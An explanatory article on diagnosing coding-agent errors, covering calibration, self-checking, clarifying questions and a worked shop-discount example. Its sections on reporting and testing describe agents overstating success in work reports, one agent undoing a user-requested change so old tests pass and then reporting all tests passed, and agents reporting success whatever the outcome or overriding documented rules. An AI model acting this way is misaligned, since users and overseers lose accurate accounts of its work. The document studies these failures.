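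OpenAI found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, but this can't fully account for the overconfidence. Even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests rejected a correct patch in every one, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%. These are still below the estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%, though only slightly for Claude.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the second copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so the instruction didn't help it tell them apart. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. With so few tasks, these differences may also be due to chance.

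The reasons a bug hunter gives can be more useful than its estimate, because a user can check them against the code. In one task, a patch added a field to a library website's search, and an ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug hunter noticed that a later function would drop the new field from the results and estimated 25%, and the patch did fail.

### Signals that the answer does not use

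Information about an error may be present inside a model but missing from its answer. While a model processes text, it represents that text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for signs of code correctness in the hidden states of four small open models.

The researchers gave each model pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one wrong, and subtracted the model's hidden state for one program from its hidden state for the other. From many of these differences, they calculated the main direction *v* along which the hidden states for correct and wrong programs differ. A new program with hidden state *h* gets the score *h · v*, which is higher the further *h* points in the "correct" direction.

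The researchers tested the score by using it to choose among four programs, only one of which was correct. On difficult tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, the program with the highest score was correct 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers instead asked the models how confident they were in each program, the best results ranged from 25% to 41%. The program to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct only 5% to 6% of the time.

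That last result is far worse than guessing, which suggests a weakness in the test. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution and the wrong ones came from language models, so the hidden states may partly have reflected which programs had a language model's style. When the researchers calculated *v* from easier tasks in another benchmark, accuracy fell to between 26% and 48%.

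A second experiment largely avoids this problem because all the candidate programs came from the model itself. Picking the highest-scoring one raised the success rate on HumanEval by 21.3% in relative terms, compared with 17.7% for an existing tool trained to rank programs. These small models therefore seem to hold some information about correctness that they don't use when they answer. Users of commercial models can't read hidden states, and the study doesn't show how strong the signal is in large models.

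### False claims in the model's reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to inspect, if the model's developer shows it. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 400 runs by four open models on SWE-Bench Pro. An automated process extracted 76,537 checkable claims about the task from the models' reasoning. An agent then compared each claim with the task description, the project's files and its libraries' documentation.

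The agent rejected 11.2% of the claims, and the researchers confirmed 86% of the rejections they checked by hand. But 96.7% of the successful runs contained at least one rejected claim. Often the model corrected itself later, or the patch didn't depend on the claim. So a false statement in the reasoning is weak evidence that the code is wrong.

The researchers then examined the 188 patches that failed, and in 127 of them traced a defect to a false claim. They found 182 such claims: 69 misdescribed the existing code, 61 misstated what the task required, 50 were wrong about whether a fix would work, and two were wrong about what the existing code lacked.

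One task was to reserve certain tags on a discussion forum for privileged users. The agent considered whether letter case mattered, wrote "Probably exact", and did not check. The forum converts every tag to lower case, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. Even if the request didn't mention letter case, the agent could have found the rule in the project's code, so the prompt would be at most partly to blame.

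To test whether the false claims had caused the defects, the researchers returned to the moment before the agent submitted its patch, corrected one claim and let the agent revise its work. The agent fixed the defect linked to that claim in 162 of 182 cases (89.0%), usually by changing a few lines. Only 21 of these corrections made the whole task pass, partly because other defects remained.

The 89% is good evidence that the models could write the right code once they had the right fact. It is weaker evidence that the false claim caused the defect, because a detailed correction also shows where to look. The researchers didn't compare the detailed correction with a vaguer message, such as "something is wrong".

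### Noticing an error by running the code

Running the code gives the model evidence it can't get by rereading. A compiler's message identifies the line that breaks a rule of the language, and a crash report shows which operation failed. A failing test shows an input, the result the program returned and the result it should have returned. In *self-repair*, the model uses this feedback to work out what went wrong and rewrite the program.

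Olausson and colleagues found in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) that having a model repair its own code often gained little over using the same computation to write new programs. The main obstacle was the model's limited ability to explain what was wrong with its code. Repair worked better when a stronger model or a person supplied the explanation.

Agents now test and repair their work without being asked. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined ten agents on tasks that they carry out by typing commands. The researchers recreated the files as they stood when each agent first had a complete solution, ran the official tests on them, and compared the results with the agent's own checks.

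The agents checked 99.53% of their solutions. The checks exposed 61.43% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired about half of the exposed errors. A reported error was real 92.65% of the time, but a solution with no reported error was correct only 51.52% of the time.

An example with similar rates shows why passing the checks meant so little. Suppose 31 of 100 first solutions are correct and 69 are wrong. The checks catch 42 of the wrong solutions and wrongly flag three correct ones. The remaining 55 pass, but only 28 of them are correct. If 80 of the 100 first solutions had been correct, the same checks would pass about 72 correct solutions and eight wrong ones, so about 90% of the solutions that passed would be correct. The reliability of a pass therefore depends on how often the model succeeds at that kind of task.

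Checking still helped the agents, whose success rate rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between their first complete solution and their final one.

The errors that remain are hard for an agent's own tests to catch. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% were wrong, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. These figures imply an error rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run.

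The tests may have exposed many errors that the agents fixed before submitting. The figures don't include those errors, so they can't show that the tests were useless. But the comparison shows that a passing run is only weak evidence that no other errors remain.

### Tests that share the model's mistake

Running a program shows what it does, but someone still has to decide what it should do. Suppose a model misreads the shop's rule, writes code that discounts single items, and then writes a test for the three-item cart. The test will probably expect $100.00, the same amount the code returns, so it will pass. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that a check is independent only if its errors have a different source from those of the work it checks. Running the code gives independent evidence of what it returns, but the test's expected value came from the same misreading as the code.

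Showing the model its own code can make its tests worse at finding faults. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after faulty code detected significantly fewer faults than tests written independently. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a Java bug in which code compares a piece of text with an object of another type. The comparison returns "false" even if the object contains the same text, and a test generated from that code can treat "false" as the correct answer.

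The problem also occurs in scientific programming, where agents often check a program against their own calculation. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed runs on engineering simulations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the calculation shared an error or an untested assumption.

Even tests written by people can mislead an agent if they are out of date. In one of Cuadron and Gupta's projects, the user had asked for a text format to be changed so that names no longer ended in a colon. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 noticed that two of the project's older tests still required the colon. It put the colon back, undoing the change the user had asked for, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

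Some mistakes are never tested for. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 run parts of a fictional company by writing code for its business software. One instruction was to order only from American vendors. The software had a field for each vendor's country, but the agent's code chose vendors whose names contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". The code ran, and the software accepted the orders.

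In another task, the agent had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. The boards were in the warehouse, but the agent assumed they were in a fridge, searched for that location, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown them away.

The agent almost always reported success, whatever the outcome. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback it received. The software rejected a misspelled field name at once but had no check for the wrong vendor. The vendor instruction was clear and the country data were available, so the model caused the error. The study covers only 20 scenarios and two models from 2025, and doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurred.

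*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that a check should establish whether the agent did what the person intended, but that nobody can measure an intention directly. The shop owner can get closer to checking what they intended by working out the expected totals by hand. If a model has to write the tests, it should work from the request in a new conversation, without seeing the code. It may still misread the request in the same way, as models do when repeated runs all produce the same wrong program.

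### Reporting the result truthfully

An agent can do real work and run tests but still give a false account of what it achieved. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 339 claims from agents' work reports with the session records. They call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or doesn't support it, whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

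| What the claim got wrong | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", when the code had gone to the wrong branch of the project |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | A guess about the cause of a silent audio player, stated as fact |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of the previous version |

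A claim can belong to more than one category. Many of the overstatements followed a successful test of something other than what the agent claimed. In one session, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it wouldn't hang, but it did hang when the user tried it with the real program.

Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 cases that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reports. They kept a case only if the user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This makes the examples reliable, but it leaves out every false claim that the user believed. People notice quickly when a "finished" feature doesn't work, but they may never find out that an explanation was wrong. The 69.3% may therefore overstate the share of false claims that concern success,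 and it doesn't measure how often agents make false claims.

The researchers took a separate random sample of 435 work reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). A report counted even if its only fault was a wrong number, so this percentage is not the share of reports that falsely claimed success.

Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems in their sessions, but a share can also grow because other problems become rarer. The study doesn't compare newer models with older ones.

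Models are better at checking a report against the record than at judging finished code. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims by comparing each report with the session that produced it. With a plain request, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With instructions based on the categories in the table, those figures rose to 87% and 91%. Checking a report is probably easier because the evidence is already in the record. A user can ask a model in a new conversation to list each claim in a report along with the command output that supports it.

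### Where newer models have improved

Newer models are better at repairing errors that someone points out. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, agents learned only that an outside check had failed. Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) repaired 35.8% of the newly failing tests, Claude Opus 5 (July) repaired 42.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 (September) repaired 60.0%. GPT-5.6 repaired 31.1% and GPT-6 Astra repaired 39.3%. Each model was repairing its own errors, so the comparison is approximate.

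Wang and colleagues saw a similar improvement in open models. When the researchers corrected a false claim, the two models from August and September 2026 fixed the linked defect every time, while their predecessors did so in 77.0% and 87.2% of cases. The newer models made more false claims in total, because they wrote much longer reasoning.

There is less evidence that models have become better at noticing errors unaided. In the review experiment, even the best of the ten models accepted correct programs only 15 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The experiment didn't include Claude Fable 5.2.

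Training can improve checking, at least in smaller models. Luo and colleagues let a small model write a solution, had a stronger model check and repair it, and trained the small model on what the stronger one did. One model with 27 billion parameters solved 46.4% of the tasks before this training and 63.3% after it. When trained instead on the stronger model's complete solutions, it solved 55.1%.

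### Finding out what the model lacked

Noticing an error and repairing it are different tasks, so the shop owner can test where the model failed. The owner saves a copy of the project and the conversation from when the model declared the program finished. Starting from that copy each time, the owner sends one of these messages and notes which one first leads to a correct program.

| Message | What it adds | What a repair suggests |
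|---|---|---|
| "Check the program against my request" | Nothing | The model could find the error but hadn't checked carefully |
| "An outside check of the program failed" | The fact that there is an error | The model could repair the error but hadn't noticed it |
| "For $30, $25 and $50, the total should be $94.50, but it is $100.00" | A case that exposes the error | The model had the skill but lacked a good test |
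| "The $40 applies to the order total" | The intended rule | The prompt lacked the rule or, if it was there, the model misread it |

If the model repairs the program once it sees a failing test, the original error came from inadequate checking rather than a lack of skill. If it succeeds only after the owner explains an intent that the original prompt left out, the prompt was insufficient. If nothing works, the task may be beyond the model, or the owner's test may be wrong.

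This reasoning holds only if the expected result follows from the original prompt. The wording "10% off orders over $40" implies the $94.50 result, so the failing test adds no new requirement. With "10% off over $40", the same test adds the requirement that the discount applies to the order. A repair would then be evidence of a gap in the prompt, even though the owner never put the rule into words.

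The message without details can also reveal the intended reading. If a request has two readings and the model learns that its program is wrong, it can switch to the other reading by elimination. The repair suggests that the model could think of both readings, in which case it might have asked which one the owner meant. It doesn't show that the model had overlooked a bug.

Cuadron and Gupta ran part of this test on a large scale, giving the models detailed descriptions of what each request required. After one message without details, GPT-5.6 fixed its code for 30.0% of the requests it had failed, and Kimi K3 for 29.5%. When the message also named the failing tests, these rates rose to 46.4% and 46.8%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra fixed about 45% without the names. Even the more detailed message gave only the names of the tests, so a user who shows the whole test may get better results.

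Repeating the message without details up to eight times raised the repair rates to 53.9% for GPT-5.6 and 58.7% for Kimi K3. These models could therefore repair at least half of the failures. The remaining failures may reflect a lack of skill, but some may come from faulty tests or gaps in the descriptions.

A repair can also seem to work when it doesn't. The model may write code that fits only the example it saw, so the owner should withhold another cart to test with, such as the one with items at $25 and $20. The model may also break something else while fixing the discount, so the owner should rerun the older tests. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, adding repair rounds raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of projects in which a previously passing test began to fail.

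Chance can affect whether a failing test passes again. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests passed after the next request even when nobody had mentioned a failure. Sending each message several times would help the owner account for this.

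## Should the model have asked?

Suppose the shop's agent applies "10% off over $40" to single items, doesn't mention that it could also apply to whole orders, and charges $100.00. When the owner adds the word "orders" and runs the request again, the total is $94.50. The missing word was part of the cause, but the owner still has to decide whether the model was also at fault for choosing a reading without saying so. It could have asked a *clarifying question*, a question a model asks the user before or while writing code to find out what they want.

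### Who should close the gap?

People can't fill gaps they don't notice. Most participants in Eibl and colleagues' study left out a requirement they had just mentioned aloud. This is a problem for the view, held by some people, that specifying the program is the user's job. They argue that only the owner knows the pricing policy, that adding a word takes a second, and that an agent that stops to ask is little use to someone who has left it to work overnight.

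Others expect a competent assistant to notice a gap in the prompt with serious consequences and ask about it, as a hired programmer probably would before changing a shop's prices. But every question takes some of the user's time, and most gaps don't matter.

As a compromise, the agent can look for the answer in the project and, if it finds none, choose an interpretation, tell the user which one, and carry on. The work isn't held up, and the user can correct a note such as "I applied the discount to each item over $40." This fails if the user doesn't read the note, or if the wrong program does damage before the user corrects it.

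### The cost of a question and the cost of a guess

Let *p* be the chance that the model's guess is wrong, *W* the cost of a wrong guess and *A* the cost of asking. Guessing costs *pW* on average. Asking costs *A*, provided the answer settles the matter. Asking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *A* / *W*.

The table applies this to the shop with made-up figures, in minutes of the owner's time. The guess is wrong 40% of the time, and a question takes five minutes. A wrong discount takes 60 minutes of refunds and repairs on the live website, but five in a throwaway script. Searching the project's files takes one minute and finds the answer half the time. Reading a stated assumption also takes a minute. The owner spots a wrong assumption in time in 70% of cases, and correcting it then takes five minutes.

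| What the agent does | Live website | Throwaway script |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 0.4 × 60 = 24 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Asks at once | 5 | 5 |
| Searches the files, then asks if necessary | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| States its assumption and carries on | 1 + 0.4 × (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 60) = 9.6 | 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 |

For the website, asking is better than guessing whenever the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 5/60, or about 8%. For the script, asking is never worth it. The figures also change with the owner's situation. If the owner is asleep and a question would delay urgent work by eight hours, it is better to proceed and state the assumption, even for the website.

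Asking about everything would take more of the owner's time than the silent guess. The models in Mitsui's study typically listed seven open points per request, most of them unimportant, and seven separate questions would take the owner 35 minutes.

The rule is hard to apply because the model has to estimate *p*. If its repeated runs all follow one reading, they show no sign of doubt. The model also has to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in its own predictions. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) bases its rule for choosing questions on this distinction. The owner can say what the $40 applies to, but can't tell the model whether its code is right.

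### 500 issues with and without questions

Wu and Fard's *HumanEvalComm* (2024) was an early test of whether models ask clarifying questions. It altered HumanEval problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, so that a good response was to ask a question. A language model answered the questions and graded them. Each problem was a single function, so the model being tested had no project to search for the answer.

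*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moved the test to real projects, comparing three settings on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

- *Full*: the model received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and couldn't ask questions.
- *Hidden*: the model received only a short summary by GPT-4o, which left out important details, and couldn't ask questions.
- *Interaction*: the model received the summary and an instruction to question the user, at most three times. GPT-4o played the user and could see the full issue and the discussion.

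All six models solved more issues with the user's answers than with the summary alone, by up to 74% in relative terms, and still more with the full issue. The table gives approximate success rates, calculated from the paper's separate results for runs in which the model learned which files to change and runs in which it didn't.

| Model | Solved with questions | Share of the full-issue rate | Implied full-issue rate |
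|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | Up to 80% | At least 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | Up to 80% | At least 35% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 9% |

The sixth model, Qwen 3 Coder, solved about 55% with questions. The rates for Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4 are uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives them as 46% and 41.8%.

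A later study, *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an underspecified version of the same benchmark. The model solved 61.2% of the issues when it could ask questions. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study, it solved 54.8% without asking and 70.4% when given the full issue.

The simulated user in Ambig-SWE could also reveal which files needed changing. Someone reporting a bug often wouldn't know this, and an agent can work it out from the code. Claude Sonnet 4 got file locations for 12% of the issues and solved 67% of those, compared with 61% of the rest, so the locations explain little of its success. They may matter more for weaker models. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% of the issues when it got the locations and under 5% when it didn't, which was worse than its result with no questions. The issues in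 the two groups differ, so this comparison can't show how much the locations helped.

### Models rarely ask unless told to

The models almost never asked questions without an instruction to do so. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, giving each model either a full issue or a summary and varying the instructions. The mildest version told the model it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told it that success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a summary and how often it asked about a full issue.

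| Model | Missed gap, mild | Needless question, mild | Missed gap, strong | Needless question, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, while DeepSeek almost stopped asking. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

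These gaps should have been easy to notice, since the summaries kept only about 18% of the original issue's words on average. A gap is much harder to notice when a request lacks only one word, such as "orders". However, the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so a model that explored the project first and asked later would appear to have missed the gap.

### Which questions help

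A question is useful if the user can answer it and the answer would change the program. In Ambig-SWE, Llama asked the simulated user for "any known workarounds or temporary fixes" for a bug, and the user didn't know of any. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method failed on a certain input, and the user named the method. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there.

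*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) measured which kinds of missing information lower a model's success rate most. The researchers removed one to three kinds of information from issues and gave 700 of the shortened versions to Seed OSS 36B, an open model. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then estimated each kind's contribution with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among several factors. Error information, such as the text of a crash report, contributed most (0.183), followed by details of how to write the fix (0.098) and facts about software versions and settings. The expected behaviour contributed less (0.057). The margins of error overlap, so the order is tentative.

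In the same study, questions that the full issue could answer tended, more than those it couldn't, to concern things a user can observe. A user can say what address appears in an error message, but probably not which internal error-handling step failed. Beyond a certain point, asking more questions didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) examined how efficiently models ask clarifying questions. It used three versions of each of 750 programming problems: one without the goal, one without some technical conditions, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. Eleven models and agents then questioned a scripted user. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions, each after 1.5 turns on average, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4 turns. Claude Opus 4.1 covered the most questions about the user's main intention, at 75.4%.

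Scores on the opening question correlated only weakly (0.32) with scores over a whole conversation, so a model may notice the first gap and still follow up badly. Every problem in ClarEval has a gap, so the scores can't show whether an agent would ask needless questions when a request is clear. *CONTRA* (2026) tests for this by including complete tasks and counting questions about them as mistakes. Its method tries to select only the questions whose answers would change what the program does.

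### Can models learn to ask?

*Asking What Matters* trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, only to write questions. Training rewarded questions that targeted important information and that a user could answer. A separate model then wrote the code. It solved 36.8% of the issues whether the questions came from the small model or from GPT-5, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. GPT-5 also simulated the user, so some of the small model's advantage may come from learning what GPT-5 would answer.

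Edwards and Schuster raised the success rate without training the model by having one agent watch for missing information while another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the rate rose from 61.2% to 69.4%, almost the 70.4% that the model reached with the full issue. A model that overlooks missing information while coding may therefore be able to notice it when that is its only job.

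According to the article about the study, this pair of agents asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. On the others, it solved 76.9%, compared with 77.6% for the version that never asked, so not asking there lowered its success rate very little. The same arrangement with Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked on 87% of them, with nearly three times as many questions each time. A benchmark that counts only solved tasks would rate the two equally, although the Kimi K2.6 version takes up much more of the user's time.

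### When to ask

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by removing a detail from a task and supplying it at a set point between 10% and 90% of the way through. The agents couldn't ask for the detail, so the results show the value of receiving it rather than how well agents ask.

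On 18 code-repair tasks, early answers helped most, but late ones still helped. When the goal was unclear and the agents never got an answer, they solved 46% of the tasks in at least one of three tries. This rose to 86% with an answer at the 10% mark and 71% with one at the 90% mark. When a rule or limit was missing, the figures were 56%, 81% and 68%. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that answers after the halfway point leave agents worse off than no answer. That claim fits only some of the tasks that didn't involve repairing code. Later answers did waste more work, however, raising the average number of discarded steps on the code-repair tasks from 0.7 to 10.4.

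When the models could choose whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude's came 50% of the way through.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most recent evidence. Its 100 tasks are based on software jobs that clients commissioned on the freelance site Upwork for at least $4,000 each. The agent questions a simulated client, with no set limit, then builds the software without further contact. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models solved under different conditions.

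| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions during coding too | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 26 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 13 | 71 |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, solving 67% of the tasks when it asked questions before coding. The very low scores without questions exaggerate the harm of guessing, because the hidden tests depend on how the program is started and what form its inputs take, and the opening request often leaves these details out. A program could therefore fail over a detail that its user could easily have changed.

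Letting both models keep asking questions while coding lowered their scores, though they still scored higher than agents that never asked. Li and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because the models mixed up new answers with old assumptions and half-finished code, much as models in Laban's experiments kept building on a premature solution. In the main experiment, the agents also stopped asking too soon. They began coding with full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model.

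An agent can also get the answer it needs and still write the wrong code. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build whole projects from vague requests and found that those that uncovered more requirements didn't necessarily pass more tests. If an agent asks the right question and then ignores the answer, the model is at fault rather than the prompt.

### What simulated users leave out

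In nearly all of these experiments, a program played the user. It replied at once, never showed impatience and had the full requirements. The experiments therefore measure how much an answer helps, but not how much the question burdens the user, which is the *A* in the calculation above. Unless the researchers add a penalty for questions, an agent can ask nine without being marked down.

Real and simulated users also give wrong or incomplete answers. SWE-Clar used another model to check each simulated user's reply before the agent saw it. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision, and in 46% of those cases a wrong answer became a right one. A real client's answers would not be checked this way. The client may also change their mind, or discover what they want only after seeing the first version.

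The simulated users could also know too little. They knew only what was in the documents, so they might reply "I don't have that information" when a real person could have looked up the answer or made a decision on the spot.

### Judging the agent by the outcome

Sometimes asking can't help because the user doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so the module would charge customers twice.

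Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs, combine it with evidence from the project, and deliver a program that meets that need. They call this ability *outcome alignment*. In 100 sessions from SWE-chat, they found that 56% of first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

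That 52% depends on a generous standard. Feng and colleagues judged that few of the later requirements in their own benchmark were clear enough in advance for an agent to act on safely. Their tasks were different, but their standard was also stricter, since an agent may be able to infer that something is needed without knowing exactly what to build.

To measure outcome alignment, Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The opening instruction for each task covered at most two of the five requirements. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each of three models met all five.

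| Model | Told to follow the instruction literally | Told to treat it as evidence | The same, after up to four submissions | Given every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |

Between submissions, a simulated user described a problem caused by the program, such as a double charge. The models could usually write the program once they knew the requirements, but they seldom worked them out. Three of the models were asked to plan first, and this didn't increase the share of tasks they completed. The researchers examined 100 failed runs. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with its own. In another 21, a test run showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it.

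These results weaken the case for relying on inspection alone. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in the records of agents' work. The agents were best at establishing the user's intention and the scope of the task, but Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, covered only about 42% of what it needed to know about the code's structure and the meaning of the data. An agent may know more than its record shows, so the true figure could be higher.

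Judging agents by outcome matches what users care about, but it can excuse those that do things nobody asked for. Some agents in Tang and colleagues' sessions knowingly did more than the developer had requested. The evidence in a project can also mislead. The shop's old rule might compare $80 with the order total because a previous programmer misunderstood the owner. An agent still has reason to check with the user before acting on an inference if the action would be hard to undo.

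### When a silent guess counts against the model

The owner can now judge the $100.00 total by what the agent could have known when it chose. If the agent overlooked a rule in the shop's files, it made a joint error. If the files contained no such rule, the answer depends on the stakes. A discount on a live website affects every customer, so a competent programmer would have asked, and guessing silently was also a joint error. In a throwaway script, it was reasonable to use a sensible default, and the error comes from the prompt. If the owner had told the agent not to interrupt, it could still have stated its assumption at the end.

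The owner can also test whether the model was able to notice the gap by sending the original request in a new conversation with one added sentence: "Before you start, ask me about anything that would change what the program does." If the model asks what the $40 applies to, it could detect the gap but didn't ask by default. If it asks only about rounding or colours, it probably overlooked the second reading. The owner should also send the completed request with the same added sentence. If the model still asks what the $40 applies to, it may ask that question whether or not there is a gap.

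## A diagnosis from start to finish, and the remedy for each result

A shop owner asks a coding agent for "10% off over $40", and the new program charges $100.00 for items at $30, $25 and $50. The owner wanted the discount on the whole order. This section applies every step of the diagnosis to this failure. The run counts in the example are invented.

### Before any new runs

The owner calculates the intended total by hand and gets $94.50, so the test is right and the program is wrong. Of the gaps in the prompt, only the missing word "orders" could explain the difference. The $100.00 total follows from a reasonable reading of the prompt, so that gap remains a possible cause.

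The session record shows that the agent opened the checkout code, found no earlier discount rule and wrote the new one without mentioning that it had made a choice. The owner's messages don't contain the rule either, so the model never received it.

### Twenty runs and one repair

The owner sends the original prompt ten times and "10% off orders over $40" ten times, each time in a new conversation with the project's files restored. A program passes if it charges $94.50 for the three items and $40.50 for a second cart with items at $25 and $20.

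For the repair attempt, the owner picks a wrong program that the model wrote from the completed prompt, or from the original prompt if there is none. The owner shows the model the failing three-item cart but not the second cart.

| Original prompt | Completed prompt | Repair attempt | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 pass | 10 of 10 pass | Passes both carts | Gap in the prompt |
| 1 of 10 pass | 1 of 10 pass | Passes both carts | Missing check |
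| 0 of 10 pass | 0 of 10 pass | Fails the second cart | Lack of skill, if the setup is sound |
| 4 of 10 pass | 7 of 10 pass | Passes both carts | Undecided |

The original prompt passed once and the completed prompt passed ten times, so the missing word was clearly part of the cause. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap this large in favour of the completed one would occur about once in 17,000 times. The repair adds no further evidence, because the failing cart revealed the missing rule. If the agent should have asked about the missing word, this is a joint error.

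**One program passes with each prompt.** Adding the missing rule to the prompt didn't help. Nine programs are wrong even though their prompt states the rule, so the model caused those errors. It fixed one of them when given a failing cart, which suggests it can probably implement the rule and lacked only a check. But "one run is one draw", as Jarmak puts it, and about one fresh program in ten passes anyway, so the fix may have been chance. The owner should repeat the repair two or three times before relying on it.

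**No passes at all.** After the repair attempt, the program charges $94.50 for the first cart but still $45.00 for the second, so the model has probably fitted its code to the example. A current model is unlikely to fail 20 times on a rule this simple, so the owner should first suspect the setup. An old file might be overriding the new code. If the setup is sound, the model lacks the skill, though ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

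Four passes against seven doesn't establish that the completed prompt is better, because equally good prompts would favour it at least this strongly about 18% of the time. The successful repair doesn't settle the question either, because seven in ten fresh programs pass without one. If the true success rates were 40% and 70%, the owner would need about 42 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of a clear result. It makes more sense to record the result as "undecided", keep the word "orders" and save both carts as tests.

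### The decision rules

When each prompt is run ten times, the completed prompt would lead by five or more passes through chance alone less than 4% of the time. The table uses a five-pass lead as its threshold. The owner reads the table from the top and stops at the first row that fits.

| Finding | Diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The test rejects a program that does what the owner wants | Faulty test | Correct the test and run it again |
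| The program is wrong under every reasonable reading | Model-caused error | Go to the repair attempt |
| The agent had the rule, or skipped a file that states it | Model-caused error if it had the rule, joint error if it skipped the file | Point to the rule, then go to the repair attempt |
| Both prompts pass nine or ten times | Occasional slip | Keep the test and run the request again |
| The completed prompt leads by five or more and passes at least nine times | Gap in the prompt, or a joint error if the agent should have asked | Add the missing information |
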